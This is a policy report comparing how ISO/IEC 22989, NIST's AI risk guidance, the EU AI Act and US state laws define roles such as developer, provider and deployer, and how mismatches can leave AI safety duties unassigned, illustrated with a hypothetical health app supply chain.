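# Responsibility Gaps Between AI Standards and Laws: How Developers, Providers, Deployers and Users Are Defined

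## What a role is in AI rules, and what a responsibility gap is

Laws and standards on artificial intelligence (AI) assign duties to people and organisations according to their role. A company that trains an AI model may count as its developer, and a company that sells a product built on the model may count as a provider. An employer or hospital that puts the product into use may count as a deployer, and the person who operates it may count as a user. Any such law or standard therefore needs a role taxonomy, which is a list of the kinds of actor involved with an AI system and a definition of each.

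Most of the terms for roles in AI come from four sources. ISO/IEC 22989 is the international standard for AI terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risk. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, is binding law, and so are the statutes of several US states. These sources define different sets of roles, and sometimes use the same word for different companies. If a duty to test a system depends on these definitions, it can apply to nobody, or to a company that can't carry it out. A responsibility gap exists when a duty meant to prevent or answer for a harm has no holder, a disputed holder, or a holder unable to perform it.

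### The AI supply chain

Few AI products come from a single company. The AI supply chain is the set of organisations that build, host, adapt, sell and use an AI model or system. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives a small example. One organisation develops a large language model, which produces text, and the maker of a healthcare app fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower job) on datasets from two unrelated hospitals. That makes four organisations before any patient has seen the app. Suppose the app advises on how urgently a patient needs a doctor. The full chain then has nine places in it:

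1. Data suppliers provide the material for training. The two hospitals are suppliers, and so are firms such as Scale AI that source and label data as a business.
2. The model developer designs and trains the model.
3. The host runs the model on its computers. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are hosts.
4. The modifier changes the model after the developer has finished with it, in this case by fine-tuning.
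5. The system builder turns the model into a working product, with a screen, instructions and safety filters.
6. The seller puts the product on the market, sometimes under its own brand.
7. The using organisation, say a clinic, brings the product into its work.
8. The end user operates the product or talks to it. At the clinic this is a nurse.
9. The affected person is whoever the output is about: the patient.

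Real supply chains are messier. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 to trace the dealings of about 9,700 organisations, which form a network rather than a line. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator, and data from end users often flows back upstream to improve the models. The map is densest around large model companies, because the search started from 36 of them, and it omits private deals. It probably covers places like the clinic least well. Still, it shows anyone drafting a rule that a role describes an activity, and that one company can hold several roles at once or a different role for each product. The app maker in the example is a modifier, a system builder and perhaps a seller.

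Knowledge is also divided along the supply chain. According to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know their model's limitations and typical failures but not how others will use it. The companies that adapt it are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they shape it for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear about the failures the developer found. A supplier may keep a risk confidential or create one without noticing, and some risks appear only when two companies' components interact. Microsoft funded this research, though its conclusion that regulators should reach further up the chain is unlikely to be one a large supplier would ask for. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, likewise conclude that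 no single actor has a complete view of a system's behaviour.

### Models and systems

The health app contains a model, but the app as a whole is a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find out how people distinguish the two. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the specification of how those numbers turn an input into an output). A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the app maker's fine-tuning changes the model, but the app maker's standing instructions to the model and any database of clinical guidelines that the app consults belong only to the system. Similarly,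 under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model becomes a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

Companies' labels don't reliably show whether a document covers only a model or also the product built on it. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4. Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering.

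The distinction matters because different companies often make the model and the app built on it. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene materials. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the developers, and not the maker of the underlying model, because components of the app had led it to produce the material. The line between the two is legally disputed in harder cases.

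### From role to duty

A rule about AI defines a role, attaches a duty to it, and penalises a holder who fails in that duty. In the AI Act, Article 3(3) defines the provider, roughly whoever develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name. Article 16 lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, meaning systems for sensitive areas such as hiring, education and healthcare. Article 53 lists the duties of providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Authorities can fine a provider that fails in its duties, but a fine is no use if the definition leaves out the company that matters or if the provider cannot do what the duty requires.

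Voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 22989 carry no fines of their own, although a contract or a statute can give a standard force by referring to it. Standards and laws can also draw on the same definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wrote a definition of "AI system" that fed into the ISO standard, NIST's guidance and the AI Act. In its 2024 explanation of that definition, the OECD deliberately left liability and responsibility to individual jurisdictions. Sun and colleagues see a possible mismatch, since European lawmakers allocate duties with wording that the OECD did not design for that purpose.

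Duties require a company to test, document, warn or monitor before anyone is harmed, and an authority can punish a breach even if no harm results. Liability determines who must pay after harm occurs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes both in European law. The AI Act assigns duties along the supply chain and treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. The revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the manufacturers of defective components and software.

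Because these are separate instruments, a gap in one does not prove a gap in the other. An injured patient might recover money from the app maker even though no law required the test that would have caught the defect. Conversely, a company might pay a fine for breaching its duty to keep records while the patient gets nothing. The two are still connected through evidence. Chaturvedi and colleagues call liability without accountability "punishment without proof", where accountability means that an identifiable actor must explain and justify its conduct to somebody who can judge it. To support a claim, an injured person often needs the records that a company had a duty to create before the harm.

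### Four kinds of gap

Responsibility gaps come in four kinds. The examples are invented and use the health app.

| Kind of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| No holder | A law obliges whoever trains a medical model to test it. The lab trained a general-purpose model, and an app maker that only writes instructions for it has trained nothing. |
| Disputed holder | A law obliges "the developer" to report serious errors. The lab and the app maker each name the other. |
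| Holder without the necessary control or information | The clinic must explain the app's advice to patients, but the lab keeps the relevant test results secret. |
| Duty lost when the role changes hands | Another company takes over the app and rebrands it. The old maker stops collecting error reports and the new one never starts. |

These two gaps need different fixes. A wider definition of "developer" would make someone responsible for the medical test that no one is now assigned to do. It would not help the clinic, which already knows its duty but lacks the lab's test results. If the clinic could get those results by asking for them, there would be no gap, because a duty that is merely inconvenient to carry out doesn't count as one.

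It is hard to say how often each kind occurs. On missing and disputed holders, Sun and colleagues write that the European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models never clearly define a model, which leaves it uncertain whether some modified models fall outside the rules. Their account includes no case of anyone escaping a duty because of this. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, worked with an external auditor on a recruitment tool at a large public-sector organisation. They write that the boundary between provider and deployer is rarely clear-cut in practice, and that it can be hard to tell whether a duty has been assigned to the right party. But they take this largely from earlier scholarship, and their paper evaluates the assessment method rather than reporting what the assessment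 found.

The argument that some duty holders cannot carry out their duties is better developed. Reed and colleagues adopt the principle, from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, that accountability makes sense only where the same party has both the knowledge and the ability to control. Because knowledge is spread along the chain, many duty holders will have one without the other. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who should do the review, what evidence they should use, and what authority they should have to overrule the system.

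### Learning machines and many hands

Philosophers used the phrase "responsibility gap" first, with a different meaning from the one in this report. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) asked who is responsible for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. He starts from the premise that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. For example, the operator is responsible if a candle burns properly and the house catches fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

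A learning machine breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The people running the building did not choose it either. Nobody had enough control over the lift to be blamed fairly. Since society will not give such machines up, it faces a responsibility gap that traditional concepts cannot bridge.

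Matthias mostly treats blame and law together, but his argument is weaker about law because strict liability exists to make somebody pay without proof of fault. He also concedes that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual. His hardest cases involve machines that keep learning in use, whereas the parameters of today's models usually stay fixed after release until somebody updates them. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces the later debate from its extension to autonomous weapons through several proposals for bridging the gap, and then offers a formal proof that accountability is impossible under specified conditions.

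The condition about knowledge and control carries over to AI rules, but the claim that no human could in principle be responsible does not. A legal gap can arise even when a machine is fully predictable, if the statute's definitions leave out the company that sold it. A legislature can close that gap by specifying who is responsible.

The "problem of many hands" is older and closer to the legal question. Thompson (1980) observed that so many government officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought it a distortion to blame whoever is at the top, or everyone collectively, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and willed. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) noted that knowledge of an organisation's defects and the power to fix them may have lain with different people.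 He proposed naming particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure, so that everybody knows whom to ask after the next failure, though he admits the irony that this adds to the number of people involved.

Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996 and returned to it as a co-author of *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). No one person makes all the decisions in a company that produces software. Separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds reused models. For example, a large company releases a general-purpose model, and a small one adapts it to a specific job. When harm follows, the original developer may deserve some of the blame if it never made clear what the model was for. Yet Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms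 as a technical challenge that people can address, a view very different from Matthias's.

A role taxonomy applies Thompson's remedy to an industry by naming who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The remedy fits imperfectly because Thompson wanted to find individuals inside an organisation, whereas AI rules mostly name organisations. A government department also has someone in charge who can reassign a neglected task, but the lab, the app maker and the clinic have no one above all three and can rely only on their contracts and the law.

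### Whether the vocabulary is to blame

Two 2026 papers define "deployer" differently. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that adapts a model and "user" for the organisation that then uses it, and they complain that the AI Act calls the second organisation the deployer. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the adapting company an "integrator" and the organisation that places the system in its workflow the "deployer". So a rule that "the deployer must monitor the system" would apply to the adapting company, such as an app maker, under the first definition, and to the organisation using the system, such as a clinic, under the second.

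However, conflicting definitions do not remove a duty by themselves. Each law applies its own definitions, so the clinic must do what the AI Act requires of it, whatever "deployer" means elsewhere. A gap could arise if a company took its role from the wrong document and neglected a duty, or if a contract used a role name from one law for a product that another law governs. Otherwise, the likely result is duplicated paperwork and legal fees. Sun and colleagues predict that unclear terms will produce misallocated duties, duplicated compliance and gaps in enforcement. Of these, duplicated compliance costs money but leaves nobody unprotected. They do not measure how often any of the three occurs. Measurement is scarce in this field. Only 28 of the 122 studies that Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed were empirical case studies.

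Differing vocabularies may cause responsibility gaps, or mainly confusion and cost. One can test any particular gap by imagining that the law in question is the only one in the world. If the duty still falls on no one able to fulfil it, the defect is in that law, and harmonising its terms with those of other laws would not fix it. If the gap disappears, the conflict between rules caused it.

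## Roles in the voluntary standards of ISO/IEC and NIST

ISO/IEC 22989 and NIST's guidance on AI risk are voluntary, but many companies use them to divide up work and draft contracts. Legislatures in Texas and Colorado have also made following NIST's framework part of a legal defence. ISO/IEC 22989 defines roles by type of organisation, while NIST mostly defines them by task and leaves open which organisation performs each task.

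### The six roles in ISO/IEC 22989

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* in July 2022. Clause 5.19 lists six stakeholder roles. Most have sub-roles, which the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2025) lists. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 5339, describes most of the roles in more detail. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications* (2024) is an identical edition of ISO/IEC 5339. The last column of the table below applies the roles to the health app from the previous section.

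| Role | What the holder does | Sub-roles | In the health app |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO AI provider | Supplies products, services or platforms that use AI | Platform provider; product or service provider | The lab, if it sells access to its model; whoever sells the app |
| ISO AI producer | Designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI | Developer | The lab and the app maker |
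| AI customer | Uses an AI product, or passes it on to users | User | The clinic; the nurse |
| AI partner | Provides services to the others | System integrator, data provider, evaluator, auditor | The two hospitals that supply data |
| AI subject | Feels the effects of the system | Data subject; other subject | The patient; people whose records trained the model |
| Relevant authorities | Make or enforce the rules | Policy makers, regulators | The health regulator |

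Under ISO/IEC 5339, a customer has a business relationship with the application's supplier, while a user need not have one. For example, a clinic that contracts for an application is a customer, and a nurse who uses it there is a user. Similarly, a developer works for a producer as an employee, contractor or partner, while the producer decides when to start and retire a product. Pivot Point Security merges the roles in each pair, for example in "AI Producer, also called AI Developer". Taken literally, that would give a freelance programmer the same role as the company that hired them.

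One organisation can hold several roles. Schellman, an auditing firm, expects most of its clients, such as cloud hosts and sellers of online software, to be ISO AI providers, and some to be ISO AI producers as well. URM Consulting says producers are usually customers too. The app maker in the example is a customer of the lab, the producer of the app and a provider to the clinic.

Such overlaps do no harm in a glossary, but if a statute required "the AI producer" to test the app for dangerous advice, it would be open to dispute whether the lab or the app maker had to do so, since both fit the term.

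ISO/IEC 22989 also has no role called deployer. Deploying is part of the ISO AI producer's role, along with designing, developing and testing. In the AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, which ISO/IEC 22989 calls the customer. A contract stating that "deployment is the supplier's responsibility" would make sense in ISO terms but could badly mislead a clinic about its position under the AI Act.

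The standard attaches no duties to any of these roles, so a company that identifies its role in clause 5.19 must look elsewhere to find out what it has to do. The standard's stated purpose is to establish terminology and describe concepts. Its formal definitions cover subjects such as data, machine learning and computer vision, and the roles come later, in a clause that explains AI concepts.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 5339

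ISO/IEC 42001 sets tasks for an individual organisation based on its roles. It is a standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services containing AI. Its definition of "interested party" refers readers to clause 5.19 of ISO/IEC 22989 for an overview of these parties.

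Pivot Point Security explains in a second article from 2025 that an organisation seeking a certificate must first determine its role, and that it may have more than one. The role affects which of the standard's requirements apply and to what extent. Later, the organisation works through a set of controls, including one on allocating responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers and customers.

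That control is the closest the ISO documents come to assigning duties along the supply chain, but it binds only the organisation that adopts the standard. Even if the clinic and the app maker both hold certificates, each could record the other as responsible for monitoring errors. An auditor who sees only one set of records might not notice the conflict. A contract signed by both would prevent it, and a careful auditor would ask to see one.

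A certificate may also cover less than its holder's name suggests. When an organisation is part of a larger entity, ISO/IEC 42001 uses "organization" to mean only the part of that entity within the scope of the management system. A software group could truthfully advertise a certificate that covers its customer-service chatbot but not its health app.

ISO/IEC 5339 takes a gentler approach and lists questions for each kind of stakeholder. An ISO AI producer should consider where its data comes from and how it is addressing risks. The supplier of an application should consider its limitations and how to monitor it in operation. Customers and users should consider how to measure its performance and who will evaluate its effectiveness. The questions are sensible, but several parties receive similar ones, and the standard does not specify whose answer takes precedence.

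One of the standard's worked examples shows the gap. Fujitsu built a system that examines ultrasonic scans of wind turbine blades for defects. Fujitsu is the application's producer, developer and supplier, while the scanner's vendor provides data. The turbine manufacturer is the customer, and its quality inspectors are the users. The system cuts the time needed to evaluate a blade by 80%, partly because the inspectors examine only the regions it flags. It detects more than 95% of various defects.

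Someone should look for the defects that the system misses. The example places Fujitsu, the manufacturer, the inspectors, the regulators and even the turbine's neighbours at the stage labelled "deploy, operate, monitor". But the boxes for what the customer and the users do at that stage are empty, and the entry on checking the model over time does not specify who does it. The actual contract between Fujitsu and its customer may well assign these tasks. As an illustration of how to use the roles, however, the example shows that a complete list of participants can leave a safety task unassigned.

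In the second example, LivePerson supplies software for customer-service chatbots. Its client is both a customer and a data provider, because the client's past conversations help train the software. The client can also build its own bots, and then it starts to resemble a producer, although its contract with LivePerson may still call it a customer.

ISO/IEC 5339 leaves governments to decide who is responsible for an AI system. Its questions for regulators and policy makers include "Who is the responsible party (e.g. AI provider, AI customer, AI user)?" The examples omit the producer, the party most likely to know how the system behaves in tests. The standard also lists questions for the community, meaning people affected by a system without making or using it, including how the effects are measured and what recourse people have. A patient affected by an app they have never heard of cannot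 answer these questions.

### Two meanings of "provider" in Europe

CEN, a European standards body, approved ISO/IEC 22989 without changes in June 2023. The resulting edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), numbered EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until December 2023 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

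The EU's AI Act, adopted the following year, defines "provider" differently. In the Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the role depends on who developed or commissioned the product and whose name it carries, whereas an ISO AI provider only has to supply something that uses AI. A firm that resells the health app under the maker's brand is therefore an ISO AI provider, but reselling it does not by itself make the firm a provider under the AI Act.

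The European edition does not change the AI Act, because CEN's rule removes conflicting national standards, not legislation. A reseller that looked up the Act's term "provider" in the European standard might unnecessarily prepare a provider's technical documentation. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A company that pays a contractor to build a system and sells the system under its own name might assume that only the contractor, as the ISO AI producer, has to test it.

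A different set of European standards will matter more for compliance. The European Commission has asked CEN and its sister body CENELEC for harmonised standards, which are written to support a particular EU law. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company applying it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the drafts are addressed to providers under the AI Act. For example, the draft on quality management, prEN 18286, requires "the provider" to identify every essential requirement that applies to each of its systems.

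ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption. Nannini and colleagues consider it unsuitable as a replacement for the harmonised standard, prEN 18286, partly because the two standards address risks to different parties. Under the AI Act, risk management must cover people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives. A certificate may still help a company organise its work.

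Some confusion over terms may remain even within the European programme, because its supporting documents include joint texts with ISO/IEC, such as one on how AI systems should keep logs. ISO/IEC 42001 and 5339 both take their terms from 22989. If the joint texts do the same, a company could find both meanings of "provider" in one set of compliance documents. The drafts were still changing in early 2026, and most were confidential, so it is too soon to say whether the final versions will have this problem.

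### The amendment on generative AI

ISO and IEC drafted ISO/IEC 22989 before ChatGPT made general-purpose models familiar, and they are now amending it. The draft *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025) adds terms such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt". Voting on the draft closed in November 2025, and publication is planned for March 2027.

The draft adds no new role. It changes clause 5.18, on the impact of AI on society, and adds new clauses beginning at 5.20, but leaves the roles in 5.19 unchanged. It defines a foundation model as one that people can readily adapt to a wide range of tasks, but no new definition covers the company that adapts it. The app maker that fine-tunes the lab's model would still have to fit into an existing category, probably developer, system integrator or both.

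The amended standard has no term for the downstream modifier. This omission does not by itself create a responsibility gap, because the standard imposes no duties, but anyone who drafts a contract or a law from it will have to invent a term. ISO and IEC registered a second amendment (2025) as a new project in October 2025, so they could still add one.

### Tasks in NIST's framework

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It uses the OECD's term "AI actors" for the people and organisations that play an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate the system.

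Appendix A of the framework describes these actors by what they do. The main tasks for tracing a duty are these:

| Task | Examples of the work | Examples of who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Set out the system's objectives and assumptions; gather and clean data | Data scientists, product managers, data providers |
| Development | Build, select, train and test models | Machine-learning experts, developers, outside suppliers |
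| Deployment | Run a pilot; check that the system works with older ones; ensure that it complies with regulations | System integrators, software developers, end users |
| Operation and monitoring | Run the system and regularly assess its output and effects | Operators, users who interpret the output, auditors, managers |
| Testing and evaluation | Examine the system or its parts; find and fix problems | Evaluators and others, throughout the system's life |
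| Procurement | Acquire models, products or services from outside | Staff with financial, legal or policy authority |
| Governance and oversight | Take responsibility for the organisation that builds or uses the system | Senior leaders and the board |

Other tasks cover human factors, expert knowledge of the field and impact assessment. The appendix also describes groups such as third-party suppliers, end users, and affected individuals and communities, who may never interact with the system.

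Roles in ISO/IEC 22989 describe an organisation's position in the supply chain, whereas many of NIST's actors are professions or departments. One clinic might include several of these actors, such as the people who procure, operate and oversee the health app. Conversely, people from several companies may share a single task. An evaluator could work for the lab, the app maker, the clinic or an independent testing firm.

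A list of tasks has several advantages. It still works when a company changes its business, and nobody has to decide whether the app maker is a developer before asking if anyone has tested the app. It suits the supply chains that Cen and colleagues mapped, in which one company does several jobs. It also includes useful work that a list of companies would not show. For example, NIST recommends that the people who verify and validate a system ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it.

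The disadvantage is that a task can be on the list with nobody assigned to it. To address this within an organisation, the framework states that the organisation should document roles and responsibilities for managing AI risk and make them clear to its staff. This resembles Thompson's proposal to name an overseer in advance. The guidance is looser between organisations. An organisation should have policies for the risks that come with outside suppliers' software and data, but the framework does not specify whether the supplier or the buyer must run a given test. It describes deciding whether AI suits a given purpose as the "joint responsibility of all AI actors".

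Someone should test whether the health app's advice is equally accurate for older and younger patients. The lab, the app maker and the clinic each have part of the knowledge needed for this test, and all three could follow NIST's framework in good faith while each expects another to run it.

### Role names in NIST's later documents

NIST's later publications use different terms for roles depending on the problem they address. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It labels groups of suggested actions with the tasks from Appendix A. It also uses "developers" and "deployers", and notes that actions relevant to one may not be relevant to the other.

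Another document from that month, SP 800-218A, gives guidance on secure software development to producers of AI models, producers of AI systems that use those models, and acquirers of those systems. These terms fit the health app, since the lab produces the model, the app maker produces the system and the clinic acquires it. ISO/IEC 22989 calls both the lab and the app maker producers, so a requirement on "the producer" would be clearer if it specified the model or the system, as NIST does. NIST's terms fit the fine-tuned model less well, because the app maker has also changed the model.

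The first version of AI 800-1, a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models, focused on the initial developers of foundation models. That version dates from July 2024. The second version, from January 2025, followed public comments and covered other actors in the supply chain more fully.

NIST's more recent security work relies even less on roles. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed control overlays (sets of security measures adapted to a particular situation) for five use cases, including using generative AI, fine-tuning predictive AI and running AI agents. Only one of the five is specifically for AI developers. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, from December 2025, is organised around the goals of securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

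| NIST document | Main way of describing who acts |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Tasks over the system's life |
| Generative AI Profile (2024) | The same tasks, plus developers and deployers |
| SP 800-218A (2024) | Model producer, system producer, system acquirer |
| AI 800-1 drafts (2024 and 2025) | Initial developer, then other actors as well |
| Control overlays concept paper (2025) | Use cases, including one for developers |
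| Cybersecurity profile draft (2025) | Security goals |

These differences don't make the documents contradictory, because a guide to writing secure code needs to distinguish the company that trains a model from the one that builds software around it, while a guide to organisational risk may not need to. But since NIST has no single definition of a developer, a contract that requires compliance with "NIST guidance" should at least name the document, and preferably state which party will carry out which task.

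### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

Following a standard does not by itself satisfy the law. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022), the British edition, carries a notice that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". However, a hospital can make ISO/IEC 42001 certification a condition of a contract and sue a supplier whose certification lapses. A court deciding whether a company was negligent may also treat widely used guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

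Texas has given NIST's guidance force by statute. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which has applied since January 2026, a defendant can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback or testing, or by following guidelines from state agencies. It can also rely on an internal review process, but only if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

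The defence covers companies that discover their own violations, so a company that follows the NIST profile perfectly but never notices its violation cannot use it. A company that finds the violation by testing its system can use the defence without having followed NIST at all. NIST's guidance serves to show that an internal review was serious.

Colorado's 2024 AI act, since repealed, had a similar but stricter provision. A developer or deployer had to discover and cure the violation, and otherwise comply with NIST's framework or another framework that the act accepted. Finding a fault through testing, which can be enough in Texas, would not have been enough without complying with a framework. The act also named ISO/IEC 42001 alongside NIST's framework as a benchmark for the risk-management programme it required of deployers.

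Such references let other bodies change what a statute requires in practice. Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so a revision by NIST could alter the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. This is a realistic possibility, since the White House's AI Action Plan called in July 2025 for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The flexibility is useful when technology changes quickly, but it gives a federal agency's edits legal consequences that the agency may not have considered.

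### What compliance with a list of tasks proves

Suppose a state law requires the developer of a medical system to test it for errors, and defines "developer" as the company that makes the final product, in this case the app maker. The app maker follows NIST's framework carefully. It lists the risks, records that the lab that built the general-purpose model is responsible for testing, and files the lab's report. The report covers the model before fine-tuning, and no one tests the finished app.

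The app maker can show that it had a process and assigned the task to someone, but not that it met its legal duty to test the product. The law determines whether the app maker may delegate that work. If it may, the lab must still run the test the law requires.

The framework also cannot determine whether the app maker is the developer, which depends on the statute's definition and the facts. A company's NIST records may help establish those facts, for instance by showing who trained the model and who approved the release. They might also hurt the company. If a file identifies the missing test as a serious risk but nobody was assigned to reduce it, a regulator has good evidence that the company knew about the risk.

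Compliance is also hard to judge. NIST does not certify organisations against its framework and expects them to choose among the suggested actions according to their circumstances, so two companies can both claim to follow it after doing quite different amounts of work. Because the Texas defence uses the word "substantially", a court must decide how much is enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides an outside opinion, but a court would still need to check that it covered the system at issue and that the organisation followed its own procedures.

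By the test from the previous section, most of this is not a clash between vocabularies, because the health app would still be untested if the state law were the only AI rule. The app maker held the duty and failed to carry it out. NIST's framework would contribute to the failure only if the app maker mistook its own allocation of tasks for the law's allocation of duties. A court applying a defence like the one in Texas could make the same mistake if it accepted a well-kept list of tasks as proof of a serious review without checking that anyone had done them.

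## Roles in the EU AI Act

Unlike the voluntary standards, the AI Act attaches enforceable duties to its roles. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, or if the EU safety laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess the product it belongs to. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use and robot-assisted surgery as one of a high-risk product. The health app could fall into either group, and some duties and dates depend on which.

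The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many of the duties but did not change the definitions of the roles.

### The definitions in Article 3

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, contains these roles:

- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then releases it under its own name or trademark, either by placing it on the market or, if it is a system, by putting it into service. It makes no difference whether anyone pays.
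- A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than in a personal non-professional activity.
- An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of somebody established outside the EU.
- A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain, apart from the provider, who makes a system available on the EU market.
- An authorised representative is located in the EU and has accepted a provider's written mandate to carry out duties on its behalf.
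- A downstream provider is the provider of a system that integrates an AI model, whether the model is its own or another company's.
- "Operator" is the collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and product manufacturers. It does not mean the person who operates the system.

In the health app's supply chain, the lab is the provider of a general-purpose model. The app maker is the provider of the app. It is also a downstream provider because the app contains the lab's model. The clinic is the deployer. If the app maker is American, a European company that first brings the app to the EU market under the American brand is an importer, and a shop that resells it is a distributor. The nurse and the patient have no role on the list.

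### Placing on the market and putting into service

Several of these definitions depend on whether a system or general-purpose model has been "placed on the market" or "made available". "Placing on the market" means making it available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, so a free app counts if it is part of a business.

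Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to the deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own system, in either case for its intended purpose. This covers systems that are never sold. For example, a hospital whose staff build a triage tool for its wards is both the provider and the deployer. A company can place either a system or a model on the market, but only a system can be put into service.

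The Act mostly exempts research, development and testing until a system is placed on the market or put into service, although tests in real-world conditions have their own rules. It covers providers anywhere in the world that sell in the EU, and providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output there.

The definition of a provider is least clear when one organisation builds a system for another. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) asks how much control or involvement makes a company the provider of something it has "had developed". A hospital that puts its own name on a tool it commissioned is clearly the provider. But if the hospital buys a nearly finished tool, asks for a few changes and uses it on its wards without branding, the words "under its own name or trademark" fit badly, and the hospital and the contractor could each argue that the other is the provider.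 The provider role would then have a disputed holder because of the Act's own wording, since no other law is involved.

### When a product manufacturer is the provider

Article 3 includes product manufacturers among the operators but does not define them. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out when a manufacturer counts as the provider of a high-risk AI system that is a safety component of its product. The product must be covered by Section A of Annex I, and the system must either go on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name or enter service under that name after the product is on the market. A lift manufacturer that buys an AI safety component from a software firm and sells it as part of a lift under its own name would therefore have the provider's duties.

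Until July 2026, this rule also covered machinery. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. For an industrial robot with an AI safety component, the requirements will instead come from the EU's Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them. In the amendments, the European Parliament and Council require the new rules to apply by 2 August 2028 "to avoid a legal gap", but there could still be a gap if the Commission is late.

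### Who owes what

The table summarises the main duties, using the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Who | Main duties | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Meet the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security; run a quality management system; complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and affix the CE marking; register Annex III systems; correct, withdraw or recall a system that fails to conform | 16 |
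| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions; assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; check any input data it controls; monitor the system, and suspend use and report if it presents a risk; keep logs it controls for at least six months; inform affected workers, and people about whom an Annex III system helps to make decisions | 26 |
| Public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy most Annex III systems; deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the results | 27 |
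| Authorised representative of a high-risk provider | Verify that the declaration and technical documentation exist; keep copies for the authorities; end the mandate if the provider breaks the rules | 22 |
| Importer of a high-risk system | Verify the conformity assessment, documentation, CE marking and appointment of a representative; hold back a system that appears not to conform | 23 |
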